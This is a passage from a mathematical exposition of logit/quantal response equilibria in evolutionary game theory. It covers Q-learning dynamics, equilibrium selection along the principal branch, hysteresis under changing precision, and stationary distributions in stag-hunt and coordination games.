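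With two different roles, however, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, show that a noisy equilibrium can have a higher total payoff than the best Nash equilibrium. This can happen when one player's mistakes benefit the other. Consider a coordination game with the following payoffs, the first player's first:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
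|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses B | 9, 4 | 2, 5 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. In the better of the two strict equilibria, both choose A and their total payoff is 11. If the first player chooses B by mistake, this lowers the first player's payoff by 1 but raises the second player's by 3. If only the first player errs, with λ = 1, the first player chooses A 73% of the time, A remains the second player's best reply, and the expected total payoff is 11.54.

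A player can benefit from their own imprecision. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) shows this in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria, with the sign of every payoff reversed. On part of the set of logit equilibria, the row player's expected payoff rises as that player's precision falls, because the column player's response helps the row player more than the lost accuracy hurts. This can't happen against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, since more precision then always raises a player's expected payoff.

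### Replicator dynamics with an entropy term

A simple learning model exactly connects logit dynamics, which describe noisy calculation, with replicator dynamics, which describe imitation or reproduction. In Q-learning, a learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff, called its Q-value. After each observation, the learner moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the payoff just received. In Boltzmann Q-learning, the learner chooses actions by applying the logit rule to these estimates. Computer scientists call the noise level 1/λ the temperature or the exploration rate, because it makes the learner try actions that currently look worse.

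Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the continuous-time version of this process. For the stag hunt, let D be the estimated advantage of Stag, the difference between the two Q-values. Each estimate moves towards the actual payoff, so

dD/dt = α(5x − 3 − D).

Since choices follow the logit rule, the log-odds of Stag are ln(x/(1 − x)) = λD. The log-odds therefore change at λ times the rate of D. They also change at the rate dx/dt divided by x(1 − x). Equating the two, replacing D with ln(x/(1 − x))/λ and choosing the unit of time to absorb the factor αλ gives

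dx/dt = x(1 − x)[5x − 3 − (1/λ) ln(x/(1 − x))].

Without the last term, this is the replicator equation. The last term comes from entropy, which measures how evenly the population is spread over the two actions: H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The derivative of H is −ln(x/(1 − x)), so the last term pushes the population towards an even mixture with strength 1/λ. Yang and colleagues call the replicator part selection and the entropy part mutation. The rest points between 0 and 1 satisfy ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(5x − 3), which is the condition for a logit equilibrium.

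Leonardos and Piliouras describe the same process as ordinary replicator dynamics in a modified game. In the stag hunt, the modified game gives each action a bonus of −(1/λ) times the logarithm of its share, so a rarer action gets a larger bonus. At λ = 2 and 97.8% Stag, the bonus is 0.01 for Stag and 1.90 for Hare. The difference of 1.89 equals Stag's payoff advantage, so neither action grows. The bonus increases without limit as an action's share approaches zero, so neither action dies out at any finite precision.

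The derivation assumes that a learner keeps both estimates equally up to date. A learner that updated only the estimate for the action just taken would rarely revise the estimate for the action it chooses less often. Kianercy and Galstyan note that a possible remedy is to divide each update by the action's frequency, which leads to the same equation.

For a single population, logit dynamics and Q-learning have the same interior rest points and the same basins, because Stag's share x moves in the same direction under both at every state strictly between 0 and 1. Under logit dynamics, x rises when the logit response exceeds it. Taking log-odds, this means that λ(5x − 3) exceeds ln(x/(1 − x)), which is also the condition for x to rise under Q-learning. The two models differ in speed and at the ends of the range. All Stag and all Hare are rest points of the Q-learning equation, as they are of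 the replicator equation, but Kianercy and Galstyan show that they are unstable under Q-learning. They are not rest points under logit dynamics.

Both dynamics also climb the same hill. The function

V(x) = 2.5x² − 3x + H(x)/λ

rises along every path until the population reaches a rest point. Its peaks are the stable equilibria, and the valley between them is the boundary of the basins. Below the critical precision it has a single peak. Leonardos and Piliouras extend this construction to any number of learners with different exploration rates, provided that the underlying game has a potential, a single function that rises whenever a player makes a profitable change. They prove that Q-learning in such games always converges to the set of quantal response equilibria.

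### How many equilibria a game can have

Kianercy and Galstyan classify all symmetric two-action games by two numbers. One is A = λ(a − c + d − b), which measures how strongly the advantage of the first action depends on x. The other is B = λ(b − d), which is λ times the advantage of the first action when nobody plays it. An equilibrium solves

Ax + B = ln(x/(1 − x)),

so the question is how often a straight line crosses the log-odds curve. The curve is least steep at x = 0.5, where its slope is 4. If A is at most 4, there is exactly one equilibrium. If A is larger, there are three when B lies strictly between two limits and one when it lies outside them. The limits are the values of B at which the line touches the curve. They meet at A = 4 and B = −2, which is the critical point of a tied game.

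For the stag hunt, A is 5λ and B is −3λ. The slope condition for three equilibria therefore holds once λ exceeds 0.8, but B enters the required interval only when λ reaches 1.378. Between these two values of λ, the response curve is steeper than the diagonal only near x = 0.6, where it lies well below the diagonal.

In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, each player gets 6 if both choose Stag and 2 if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the Hare player gets 3 and the Stag player gets 0. The advantage of Stag is 5x − 2, which mirrors the running example, so the critical precision is again 1.378. Below that precision, however, most players choose Stag, because Stag is risk-dominant in this game. More generally, Kianercy and Galstyan find that the equilibrium that survives high noise is connected to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

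They also study two learners who may have different payoffs. If one wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, there is always a single rest point. If both learners have the same precision, three rest points can exist only in games with several Nash equilibria. If their precisions differ, three can exist even in a game with a single Nash equilibrium. The extra ones disappear when both learners become very precise, so they don't correspond to any Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras show that in every logit equilibrium of a stag hunt between two such learners, both play Stag more than 60% of the time or both play it less than half the time, whatever their exploration rates.

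Kianercy and Galstyan argue that two learners with two actions each always settle at a rest point, because exploration makes volumes in the state space shrink over time, which rules out cycles. They suspect that the cycles in an earlier report were actually slow convergence. Yang and colleagues later formally proved convergence.

### Stability without solving the game

Exact solutions are rarely available for larger games, but Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, prove two theorems that hold for any number of populations and actions. If noise is low enough, every strict Nash equilibrium has a stable logit equilibrium near it. There is only one logit equilibrium when noise is high enough, and the dynamics converge to it from any starting point. A game with several strict equilibria must therefore go from several stable logit equilibria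 to one as noise rises, though the theorems do not determine at which precision this happens.

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) gives a condition that can be checked from the payoff matrix. If λ times the matrix's largest amplification factor is below 2, there is only one logit equilibrium, and the population converges to it from any starting mix of actions. The amplification factor is the size of the payoff differences that a small change in the mix produces, relative to the size of that change. The threshold is 2 because the logit response to a change in payoffs is at most λ/2 times as large as the change, measured by Euclidean distance. Below the threshold, the response to any deviation is therefore smaller than the deviation itself, so deviations shrink over time.

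In the stag hunt the factor is 2.5, so Wang's condition guarantees a single equilibrium for λ below 0.8. The older condition that Wang improves on guarantees it only below 0.16. Wang also gives a minimum speed of convergence. At λ = 0.4, for instance, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t/2).

The constant can't be improved for games in general, because in a tied two-action game the equilibrium splits at 2. But Wang's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a game that violates it may still have only one equilibrium. For the stag hunt, the condition leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.378 undecided.

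With three actions, a population that settles at both low and high noise can cycle at intermediate noise. Cianfanelli and Como simulate a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and a loss −1 but a tie pays 2, so players do best by matching. At λ = 5, the population settles near a single action, and its starting point determines which one. At λ = 1, it converges to equal shares of all three. At λ = 2, some paths approach a cycle.

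*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) studies Q-learning in games with many players and actions and randomly drawn payoffs. It calculates the exploration rate above which learning leads to the same equilibrium from every start. This critical rate rises with the number of players and with the alignment of their payoffs. When many players have identical payoffs, the critical rate is about twice as high as in zero-sum games. Below it, learning in coordination games converges to different equilibria from different starts, as in the stag hunt.

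### Which differences vanish at high precision

In a symmetric two-action game with a single population, most differences between logit and replicator dynamics vanish as the precision λ grows. Gavin and colleagues prove that the logit equilibria converge to the full set of Nash equilibria, including the mixed one, and that their stability becomes the same as under replicator dynamics. The boundary between the basins of attraction also converges to the mixed equilibrium. For example, a population that starts at 65% Stag ends at Hare when λ = 2. When λ = 3, it ends at Stag, as it does under replicator dynamics.

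The speed of change does not converge to the speed under replicator dynamics. At very high precision, almost every revising player chooses the better action, however small its advantage. A population above the boundary therefore approaches all Stag at a rate that depends only on how often players revise. Under replicator dynamics, doubling the payoffs doubles the speed.

With two populations, this difference in speed can change which equilibrium they reach. In Zhang's example from the previous section, the first population is indifferent when y = 0.6 and the second when x = 0.3. Replicator dynamics starting from the centre leads to (1, 1) if the second population's payoff scale c is 0.5 and to (0, 0) if it is 0.1.

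Under logit dynamics with very high precision, c has no effect. Players in the first population switch to their second action whenever they revise, so x falls as 0.5·exp(−t) and would reach 0.3 after 0.51 units of time. In the second population, 1 − y falls as 0.5·exp(−t), so y reaches 0.6 sooner, after 0.22 units. The populations therefore go to (1, 1) for both values of c. The same calculation for other values of p and q shows that the path from the centre always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in this limit.

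Boltzmann Q-learning has the same rest points as logit dynamics, but its equation approaches the replicator equation as λ grows. Q-learning therefore leads to (0, 0) when c = 0.1 if both populations learn at the same rate and with the same precision. Even when the logit equilibria are known and precision is very high, the outcome still depends on whether players respond to current payoffs or to slowly updated estimates of them.

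The same caution applies to games with three or more actions. At high precision, logit dynamics approaches best-response dynamics, which behaves differently from replicator dynamics in Golman and Page's examples.

At every finite precision, noise in logit dynamics keeps some players trying every action, whereas under replicator dynamics an action that nobody plays never returns. In a finite population, this noise also eventually ends a Stag convention, although the convention lasts longer at higher precision.

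## Following the equilibrium as precision rises or falls

The calculations so far used a fixed precision λ for each population, but in practice λ can change. Experience can raise it by making people better at judging which action has the higher payoff, and halving all payoffs has the same effect on logit choice as halving λ. If λ changes slowly compared with how often players revise their actions, the population stays close to a logit equilibrium as that equilibrium moves. Following the equilibrium from random choice gives a prediction that doesn't depend on any earlier convention. Lowering λ and then raising it again can move a population permanently from one convention to another.

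### The principal branch

McKelvey and Palfrey's procedure starts at λ = 0, where every action has the same probability, and follows the logit equilibrium continuously as λ increases. This path is called the principal branch, and the Nash equilibrium it approaches is called the limiting logit equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the principal branch runs through the mostly-Hare equilibria, so the limiting logit equilibrium is all Hare. The mostly-Stag equilibria that appear at λ = 1.378 lie on a separate curve, which the procedure never reaches.

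The branch leads to a single equilibrium for a geometrical reason. Each logit equilibrium can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are λ and the shares of the actions. In almost all games, these points form smooth curves that don't cross, fork or stop at any positive λ. Close to λ = 0 there is only one equilibrium, because choices hardly respond to what others do. The curve that starts there can't come back to λ = 0, and the shares can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the curve must reach arbitrarily high λ. At high λ, an action with a noticeably lower payoff than another is almost never chosen, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends this result from logit to other smooth choice rules that favour better actions and approach best response as noise vanishes.

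The exceptions are games in which the curves cross. In the tied stag hunt, where a hare is worth 2.5, the principal branch forks at λ = 0.8, so the procedure does not select an equilibrium. Any small change in the payoffs that breaks the tie removes the fork.

Zhang also notes that a principal branch can bend backwards, so following it requires lowering λ for a while. A population whose precision only rises can't follow such a bend and has to jump to another equilibrium. The limiting logit equilibrium is still well defined, but the population may not reach it.

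In symmetric two-action games, the branch always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. At x = ½ the risk-dominant action has the higher expected payoff, so any quantal response rule gives it a probability above one half. This means x = ½ is not an equilibrium at any positive λ, so the branch can't cross it and stays on the side where most players choose the risk-dominant action. The mixed equilibrium is on the other side, so the branch can only approach the risk-dominant Nash equilibrium. The proof doesn't use the logit formula, so it also holds for probit.

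With three actions, the result no longer holds. Zhang gives this symmetric coordination game, in which the entries are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| Own action | Against First | Against Second | Against Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

First is the best reply whenever at least half the population plays it, which is a natural extension of risk dominance to larger games. Third is the best reply to random choice, which gives every action an equal share. But Zhang computed the principal branch with the game theory software Gambit and found that it leads to everyone playing Second. Third becomes the most common action at low precision, and Second earns more against Third than First does. Second therefore becomes more common than First and, at higher precision, more common than Third. Zhang proves that in a symmetric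 coordination game the branch must lead to an action if that action is the only best reply whenever no other action is more common. First does not meet this condition because Third is a better reply to equal shares.

### Two populations: a claim and its correction

Research on where the branch leads has a more complicated history for games with two roles. As in the section on replicator dynamics, let x and y be the shares of the first and second populations that play their first actions. The first population is indifferent when y = q, and the second is indifferent when x = p. The payoff scale of the second population relative to the first is c. The equilibrium (1, 1) is risk-dominant when p + q < 1.

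In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, Turocy (2005) developed a numerical method for following the principal branch and claimed that in 2×2 games the branch converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy interpreted the branch as an analogue of the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance. That procedure always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so the claim was plausible.

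Zhang found the mistake in Turocy's proof, which had replaced risk dominance with a stronger condition. Under that condition, each population's action must be the better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. For (1, 1), this means that p and q are both below ½. In that case, the branch does lead to (1, 1) for any c. But (1, 1) can also be risk-dominant when p is well below ½ and q is slightly above it, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Zhang and Hofbauer published the correction in 2016 in the same journal as Turocy's paper.

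To find out what happens in the remaining cases, measure payoffs so that the first population's losses from deviating alone at the two equilibria add up to 1. The logit equilibria then satisfy

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(y − q)

ln(y/(1 − y)) = λc(x − p).

Multiply the first equation by c(x − p) and the second by (y − q). The right-hand sides are then equal, so λ drops out:

c(x − p) ln(x/(1 − x)) = (y − q) ln(y/(1 − y)).

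Every logit equilibrium lies on this curve in the square of possible states. Near one half, ln(x/(1 − x)) is approximately 4(x − ½), so the curve is approximately

c(x − p)(x − ½) = (y − q)(y − ½).

Write m for the midpoint between p and ½, and n for the midpoint between q and ½. Completing the squares gives

(y − n)² − c(x − m)² = ¼[(q − ½)² − c(½ − p)²].

This is a hyperbola, a curve with two separate pieces, and the principal branch starts on the piece that contains the centre of the square. Suppose that p < ½ < q. The sign of the right-hand side determines where the branch goes:

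- If the right-hand side is positive, y can never equal n. The branch starts with y = ½, below n, so y stays below n and never reaches q. The first population always earns more from its second action, and the branch ends at (0, 0).
- If it is negative, x can never equal m. The branch starts with x = ½, above m, so x never falls to p. The second population always earns more from its first action, and the branch ends at (1, 1).

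The dividing line is where the right-hand side is zero, with p and q on opposite sides of one half:

q = ½ − √c(p − ½).

The branch leads to (1, 1) below this line and to (0, 0) above it. The line coincides with the boundary for risk dominance, p + q = 1, only if c = 1.

### Two worked cases

When c = 0.25 and p = 0.3, the dividing line is at q = 0.6, and Zhang's exact value is 0.6005. The equilibrium (1, 1) is risk-dominant for every q below 0.7, so for q between 0.6005 and 0.7 the branch leads to the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant.

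If q = 0.65, for example, a lone deviator at (1, 1) loses 0.35 in the first population and 0.175 in the second. At (0, 0) the losses are 0.65 and 0.075. The products are 0.061 and 0.049, so (1, 1) is risk-dominant. Solving the two equilibrium equations numerically gives the principal branch for this game and for the same game with q = 0.55:

| Precision λ | q = 0.65: x | q = 0.65: y | q = 0.55: x | q = 0.55: y |
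|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 43% | 52% | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 37% | 52% | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 28% | 49% | 58% | 60% |
| 8 | 14% | 42% | 82% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When q = 0.65, the first population moves towards its second action as soon as λ rises, because far fewer than 65% of the second population play their first action. The second population initially moves towards its first action, but it has less at stake, so its choices remain close to random and y never exceeds 52%. At λ = 5.65, the first population's share x falls to 30%. Beyond that point, the second population also prefers its second action, and both shares go to zero.

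When q = 0.55, the first population's share x again falls at first, to a minimum of about 48.7% near λ = 2.2. This time the second population's share y reaches 55% at λ = 4.0, where the first population is indifferent and x is back at one half. As λ increases further, both shares rise to 100%. Anyone who extrapolated from the early fall in x would predict the wrong equilibrium. This reversal differs from the fall in average payoff that more precision can cause in the stag hunt, where the share playing Stag on the principal branch moves in only one direction.

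The speed at which precision rises also affects which equilibrium the populations reach. In the game with q = 0.65, suppose both populations start at one half and have very high precision from the beginning. As in the previous section's high-precision example, y reaches its threshold of 0.65 after 0.36 units of time, before x falls to 0.3, so both populations go to (1, 1), the risk-dominant equilibrium. If precision rises gradually instead, the same game, choice rule and starting state lead to the other equilibrium.

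The replicator path from the centre, by contrast, leads to the same equilibrium as the principal branch in nearly every game. The approximate condition derived earlier for that path to reach (1, 1), √c(½ − p) > q − ½, gives the same dividing line. In the example with c = 0.25 and p = 0.3, the exact boundary is q = 0.6011 for the replicator path and 0.6005 for the principal branch. The two processes have different mechanisms, but in both, the population with larger payoffs responds more strongly at the start.

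### A quick test that uses only payoffs

The exact position of the dividing line depends only slightly on the distribution of the payoff disturbances. Zhang calculated it for six choice models, including logit, probit and one with Cauchy disturbances, which often take extreme values. All six lines have the same straight-line approximation near the centre. Zhang also proves that, for every symmetric, single-peaked distribution of noise in the payoff comparison, the branch leads to (1, 1) if (1, 1) is risk-dominant and x + y starts by rising, and to (0, 0) if (0, 0) is risk-dominant and x + y starts by falling. The shape of the noise can affect which equilibrium the branch reaches only when risk dominance and the initial direction of x + y favour different equilibria, as in the example with q = 0.65.

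One of the six models, Harsanyi's logarithmic game, has an exact and simple answer. Each player's payoff in this model includes a penalty that grows without limit as the player's choice approaches certainty. As the penalty's weight goes to zero, the branch leads to (1, 1) if

√(1 − q) + √(c(1 − p)) > √q + √(cp).

For each equilibrium, the rule adds the square roots of the players' losses from deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger sum is the limit. Risk dominance multiplies the same losses instead. Zhang suggests the square-root rule as an approximation for other kinds of noise, since it can be applied directly to a payoff table. In the game with q = 0.65, the sums are 1.010 for (1, 1) and 1.080 for (0, 0), so the rule correctly gives (0, 0). With q = 0.55, they are 1.089 and 1.015, and it correctly gives (1, 1).

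The rule also shows why scale matters here but not for risk dominance. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 100 multiplies both of the products that risk dominance compares by 100, so the comparison stays the same. In the sums that the rule compares, only that player's terms increase, by a factor of ten. If the second population's payoffs are negligible, that population chooses at random until λ is very high, and the outcome depends only on whether the first population prefers its first action against an opponent who chooses at random.

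### Actions that nobody ends up choosing

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. No player uses such an action in a Nash equilibrium, but under logit choice with finite precision, players use every action some of the time. Leaving a strictly dominated action out of the model can therefore change where the branch leads.

Zhang's example starts from a symmetric two-action game. The first action pays 5 against itself and 2 against the second, while the second pays 1 against the first and 4 against itself. The first action is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so the branch leads to it. At λ = 1, 98% of players already choose it. Now add a third action:

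| Own action | Against First | Against Second | Against Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Second strictly dominates Third, and the payoffs between First and Second are unchanged. But the branch now leads to everyone playing Second. At λ = 1, 77% choose Second, 13% choose Third and 10% choose First.

This follows from comparing Third with First. Third earns 6x₃ − 5x₁ more than First, where x₁ and x₃ are the shares of players choosing First and Third. This difference is positive whenever Third is at least as common as First. The two are equally common at λ = 0, so Third earns more there and becomes more common than First as soon as λ rises. Their shares can never become equal again along the branch, because Third would still earn more at that point and players would choose it more often. First therefore can't take over. As λ grows,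 Third disappears because it is dominated, which leaves only Second.

Zhang proves that the same construction works for any strict equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game. In the stag hunt, for example, suppose we add a third action that pays 4 against Stag, −1 against Hare and 8 against itself, while Stag earns 9 and Hare earns 3 against it. The new action always pays 1 less than Stag, so it is strictly dominated. Yet adding it makes the principal branch lead to all Stag instead of all Hare.

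Even listing an existing action twice can have this effect. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, uses a game from Goeree and Holt's experiments in which the column player can opt out. In this table the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Low | High | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 160, 40 |
| High | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

The principal branch leads to both players choosing High when the table has one column for opting out, but to both choosing Low when it has two identical ones. The second column raises the column player's probability of opting out at λ = 0 from a third to a half, which makes Low more attractive to the row player because Low is the better reply to opting out.

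Hilbe proves that no solution concept can avoid the problem if its predictions vary smoothly with the payoffs, as those of logit equilibrium do along a branch at finite λ. Suppose that duplicate columns never affect the prediction, and take a table with three identical copies of a column. Changing a payoff slightly in one copy leaves one old and one new version of the column, apart from duplicates. Making the same change in two copies leaves the same two versions, so both changes must have the same effect on the prediction. But for small changes, the effect of altering two copies is the sum of the effects of altering each one, so altering the second copy must have no effect. Repeating the argument shows that the row player's payoffs have no effect at all, so the concept could not rank a good action above a dominated one.

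Hilbe concludes that smooth concepts such as quantal response equilibrium are useful for analysing a game whose actions are already specified, but unsuitable for theoretical work in which the right payoff table is unclear. Zhang disagrees that this sensitivity deprives the method of empirical content. In experiments that Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1990, dominated actions influenced which equilibrium people reached, although they were never the outcome. If so, a theory that leaves out such actions is incomplete. Both arguments imply that the list of actions is part of the model, so anyone who applies the limiting logit equilibrium needs a reason to believe that the players consider each listed action, and consider it separately from the others.

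### Lowering precision and raising it again

Suppose a population in the stag hunt starts at the mostly-Stag equilibrium for λ = 2. As λ slowly falls, most of the population keeps playing Stag until λ drops below 1.378. The mostly-Stag equilibrium then disappears, and the population shifts to Hare. Raising λ back to 2 doesn't restore Stag, because the population is now on the principal branch, where only 0.3% play Stag. This permanent effect of a temporary change in a parameter is called hysteresis.

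However, the noisy period must last long enough for the share playing Stag to fall below 67.2%, the boundary between the basins at λ = 2. If λ drops suddenly from 2 to 1, this takes about four units of time under logit dynamics, or about four revisions per player. After a shorter disturbance, the population returns to Stag.

With two populations, temporary noise can also move players to a better equilibrium. Yang and colleagues give a game in which the first population earns 10 at (1, 1) and 5 at (0, 0), the second earns 2 at (1, 1) and 4 at (0, 0), and both earn nothing if their choices differ. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, since 10 × 2 = 5 × 4, but (1, 1) has the higher total payoff. The players start near (0, 0). The second population's precision stays at 0.5, while the first's falls from 1 to 0.2 and then returns to 1.

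| Stage | Precision of the first population | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5% | 14% |
| Noisy period | 0.2 | 57% | 43% |
| Precision restored | 1 | 99.7% | 73% |

Both precisions end where they began, but the total payoff per pair rises from about 7.5 to 8.7. The fall in precision could have been much smaller, because the equilibrium near (0, 0) disappears once the first population's precision is below about 0.66.

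The outcome depends on how precise the second population is during the noisy period. If the first population chooses at random, the second population's payoff advantage for its first action is 2 × ½ − 4 × ½, or −1. At precision μ, it then plays its first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(μ)). The first population prefers its own first action if this probability exceeds ⅓, which requires μ to be below ln 2, or about 0.69. At μ = 0.5, the first population therefore returns to its first action as its precision recovers, while at μ = 1 the populations would return to (0, 0) after the same temporary noise.

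Yang and colleagues use this to move a population to the equilibrium with the higher total payoff. Because scaling down payoffs is equivalent to lowering precision, a planner could create the noisy period with a temporary flat tax. Lowering the first population's precision from 1 to 0.2 corresponds to taxing away 80% of its payoffs. The method can reach either equilibrium when one population loses more by deviating from the first equilibrium and the other loses more by deviating from the second, as in this example. If both lose more by deviating from the same equilibrium, the method can move them only to that one. In a two-population stag hunt, both lose more by deviating from Hare, so no schedule of taxes or noise of this kind moves players from Hare to Stag.

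Leonardos and Piliouras studied the same effect in learning algorithms, where the designer can set how much the learners explore. In their stag hunt between two Q-learners, temporary exploration by one learner is enough to end a Stag convention, whatever the other learner does. A learner who explores heavily plays Stag about half the time, and the partner needs at least 60% to prefer Stag. The partner therefore shifts towards Hare, and when the explorer becomes precise again, Hare is the better reply. Neither learner can return to Stag, because no logit equilibrium of this game lies between 50% and 60% Stag.

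Leonardos and Piliouras describe this as what happens when the learners' interests are aligned, but their theorem instead requires that both learners have the same better reply to an opponent who chooses between the two actions by coin toss. The two conditions coincide in the games they simulate. They can differ in other games, because a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action can change which equilibrium a player prefers without changing any logit response.

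When the condition fails, the exploration schedule can affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Leonardos and Piliouras give an example using a battle of the sexes game. The first learner gets 1.5 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0), the second gets 1 at (1, 1) and 2 at (0, 0), and both get 0 if their actions differ, so (0, 0) is risk-dominant. In both cases they compared, the first learner's exploration rose from a low level and then fell to zero. The pair reached one equilibrium when the second learner used the same schedule, and a different one when the second learner's exploration started high and declined steadily.

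The dividing line for the principal branch helps to explain this. In this game p = ⅔, q = 0.4 and c = 1.2. If both learners start from random choice and are always equally precise, the branch leads to (0, 0). If the second learner's precision is always a fixed fraction of the first's, c is multiplied by that fraction. According to the dividing line, the branch then leads to (1, 1) once the fraction falls below about 0.3. The learner who remains noisy for longer has less influence on the outcome.

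Temporary exploration can greatly raise or lower payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, there are games in which exploration multiplies every learner's eventual payoff by at least that factor, and others in which it divides the payoff by at least that factor. They also simulated a randomly generated game with ten actions per learner and a shared potential. Before exploration, learners from different starting points settled at different equilibria. After a cycle of high and then declining exploration, all of them reached the same one, which happened to be the best. In the stag hunt, however, such uniform convergence can lead everyone to the worse equilibrium.

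Harris, McCallum and Harré prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that the logit equilibria of asymmetric two-player, two-action games can change abruptly in only two ways. At a fold, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and disappear, as the mostly-Stag equilibrium does at λ = 1.378. At a cusp, two lines of folds meet. In games with a cusp, such as the battle of the sexes, a suitable pair of precision schedules can go around the cusp and move the players smoothly from one equilibrium to the other.

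### Does precision keep rising?

The limiting logit equilibrium is a forecast only if precision increases without limit. McKelvey and Palfrey expected precision to increase because players who repeatedly observe the payoffs of their actions estimate those payoffs more accurately. That reasoning works if the payoffs stay roughly the same while players observe them, but if everyone's behaviour keeps changing, old observations are a poor guide to current payoffs.

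*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) makes this condition part of the model. Precision starts at zero and rises in small steps. After each step, all players repeatedly switch to the logit response to one another's latest behaviour. If behaviour settles at a stable equilibrium, precision can rise again. If it doesn't, players have no stable payoffs to learn from, and precision stops at the last level at which behaviour settled. Compte calls this level the limit precision. It is specific to each game. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the limit precision in inverse proportion, so the predicted behaviour stays the same.

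Compte's simplest example is a symmetric game with four actions:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | θ |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For θ below 1, the only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose action 4. The first three actions beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When θ = 0.49, precision rises without limit and players learn to choose action 4. When θ = 0.7, behaviour becomes unstable once precision exceeds 2.62, and at that point only 34% of choices are action 4. Action 1 does nearly as well as action 4 and remains common, which makes action 2 attractive, then action 3, and then action 4 again. Behaviour would be stable again above a precision of 7.24, but players who improve gradually never reach that level. When θ = 0.9, the unstable range extends from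 2.42 to 29.

Compte concentrates on games with a single equilibrium outcome, but the same test also applies to coordination games. In the stag hunt, the principal branch is stable at every precision, because a small change in the share playing Stag changes the logit response by less than 0.6 times as much, so deviations die out. The two-population examples with q = 0.65 and q = 0.55 are also stable at every precision in the table. In these games, each population's response increases with the other's share, which rules out the cycling that stops learning in Compte's example.

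With three actions, a coordination game can have a barrier. In the previous section's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 2. Every pair of matching actions is a strict equilibrium, and the branch from random choice stays at equal shares because the three actions are symmetric. A small deviation from equal shares rotates among the actions, and each round of responses multiplies its size by λ√7/3, so deviations grow once λ exceeds 3/√7, or about 1.13. Under Compte's rule, precision would stop rising at that threshold, with players still choosing at random. They would match only a third of the time and earn ⅔ on average, although they could earn 2 by coordinating on any one action.

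This barrier depends on how quickly players adapt, as Compte acknowledges for the method in general. If only a few players revise at a time, as in logit dynamics, equal shares remain stable until λ reaches 1.5. Players who adapt more slowly can therefore become more precise before their behaviour starts to cycle.

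## Finding where a finite population spends its time

A finite population with finite precision never settles permanently at one equilibrium. Suppose ten hunters with λ = 2 all play Stag, and one randomly chosen hunter at a time revises by the logit rule. The chance that the next four revisions all switch players from Stag to Hare is about 1 in 43,000. Each remaining Stag player then faces nine others, of whom five (56%) play Stag, and would do better with Hare. Given unlimited time, such a run of errors will happen, and so will an even rarer run that leads back to Stag.

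It is therefore more useful to ask how much time the population spends in each state. In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) point out that the logit rule can take N players from any combination of actions to any other within N revisions. This guarantees a unique stationary distribution, and the share of time the population spends in each state approaches that distribution in the long run from every starting point. They propose using this distribution instead of a Nash equilibrium as the prediction for a game. They want a prediction that allows for noise, always exists, is unique and is reached quickly. In coordination games with high precision, the distribution is not reached quickly, because the time needed grows exponentially with λ.

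### Balancing the moves in each direction

Let k be the number of Stag players among N, and suppose each player is equally likely to meet any of the others. When k rises to k + 1, a Hare player has revised while facing k Stag players. When it falls from k + 1 to k, a Stag player has revised, again facing k Stag players. Both compare the same payoff advantage,

Δ = 5k/(N − 1) − 3.

The chance that a revision raises k by one is (N − k)/N times the logit probability of Stag. From k + 1, the chance of a move back is (k + 1)/N times the logit probability of Hare. Since k changes by at most one at a time, the population must move from k to k + 1 as often as it moves back, apart from at most one move. If P(k) is the long-run share of time with k Stag players, this gives

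P(k + 1)/P(k) = (N − k)/(k + 1) · exp(λΔ).

Multiplying these ratios together, starting from k = 0, gives the whole distribution:

P(k) is proportional to C(N, k) · exp(λ[5k(k − 1)/(2(N − 1)) − 3k]).

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k players hunt Stag. With ten players there is one way for all to play Hare but 252 ways for five to play each action. In a large population, the logarithm of C(N, k) is approximately N times the entropy H(x), so the log-probability of state x is, up to a constant, about

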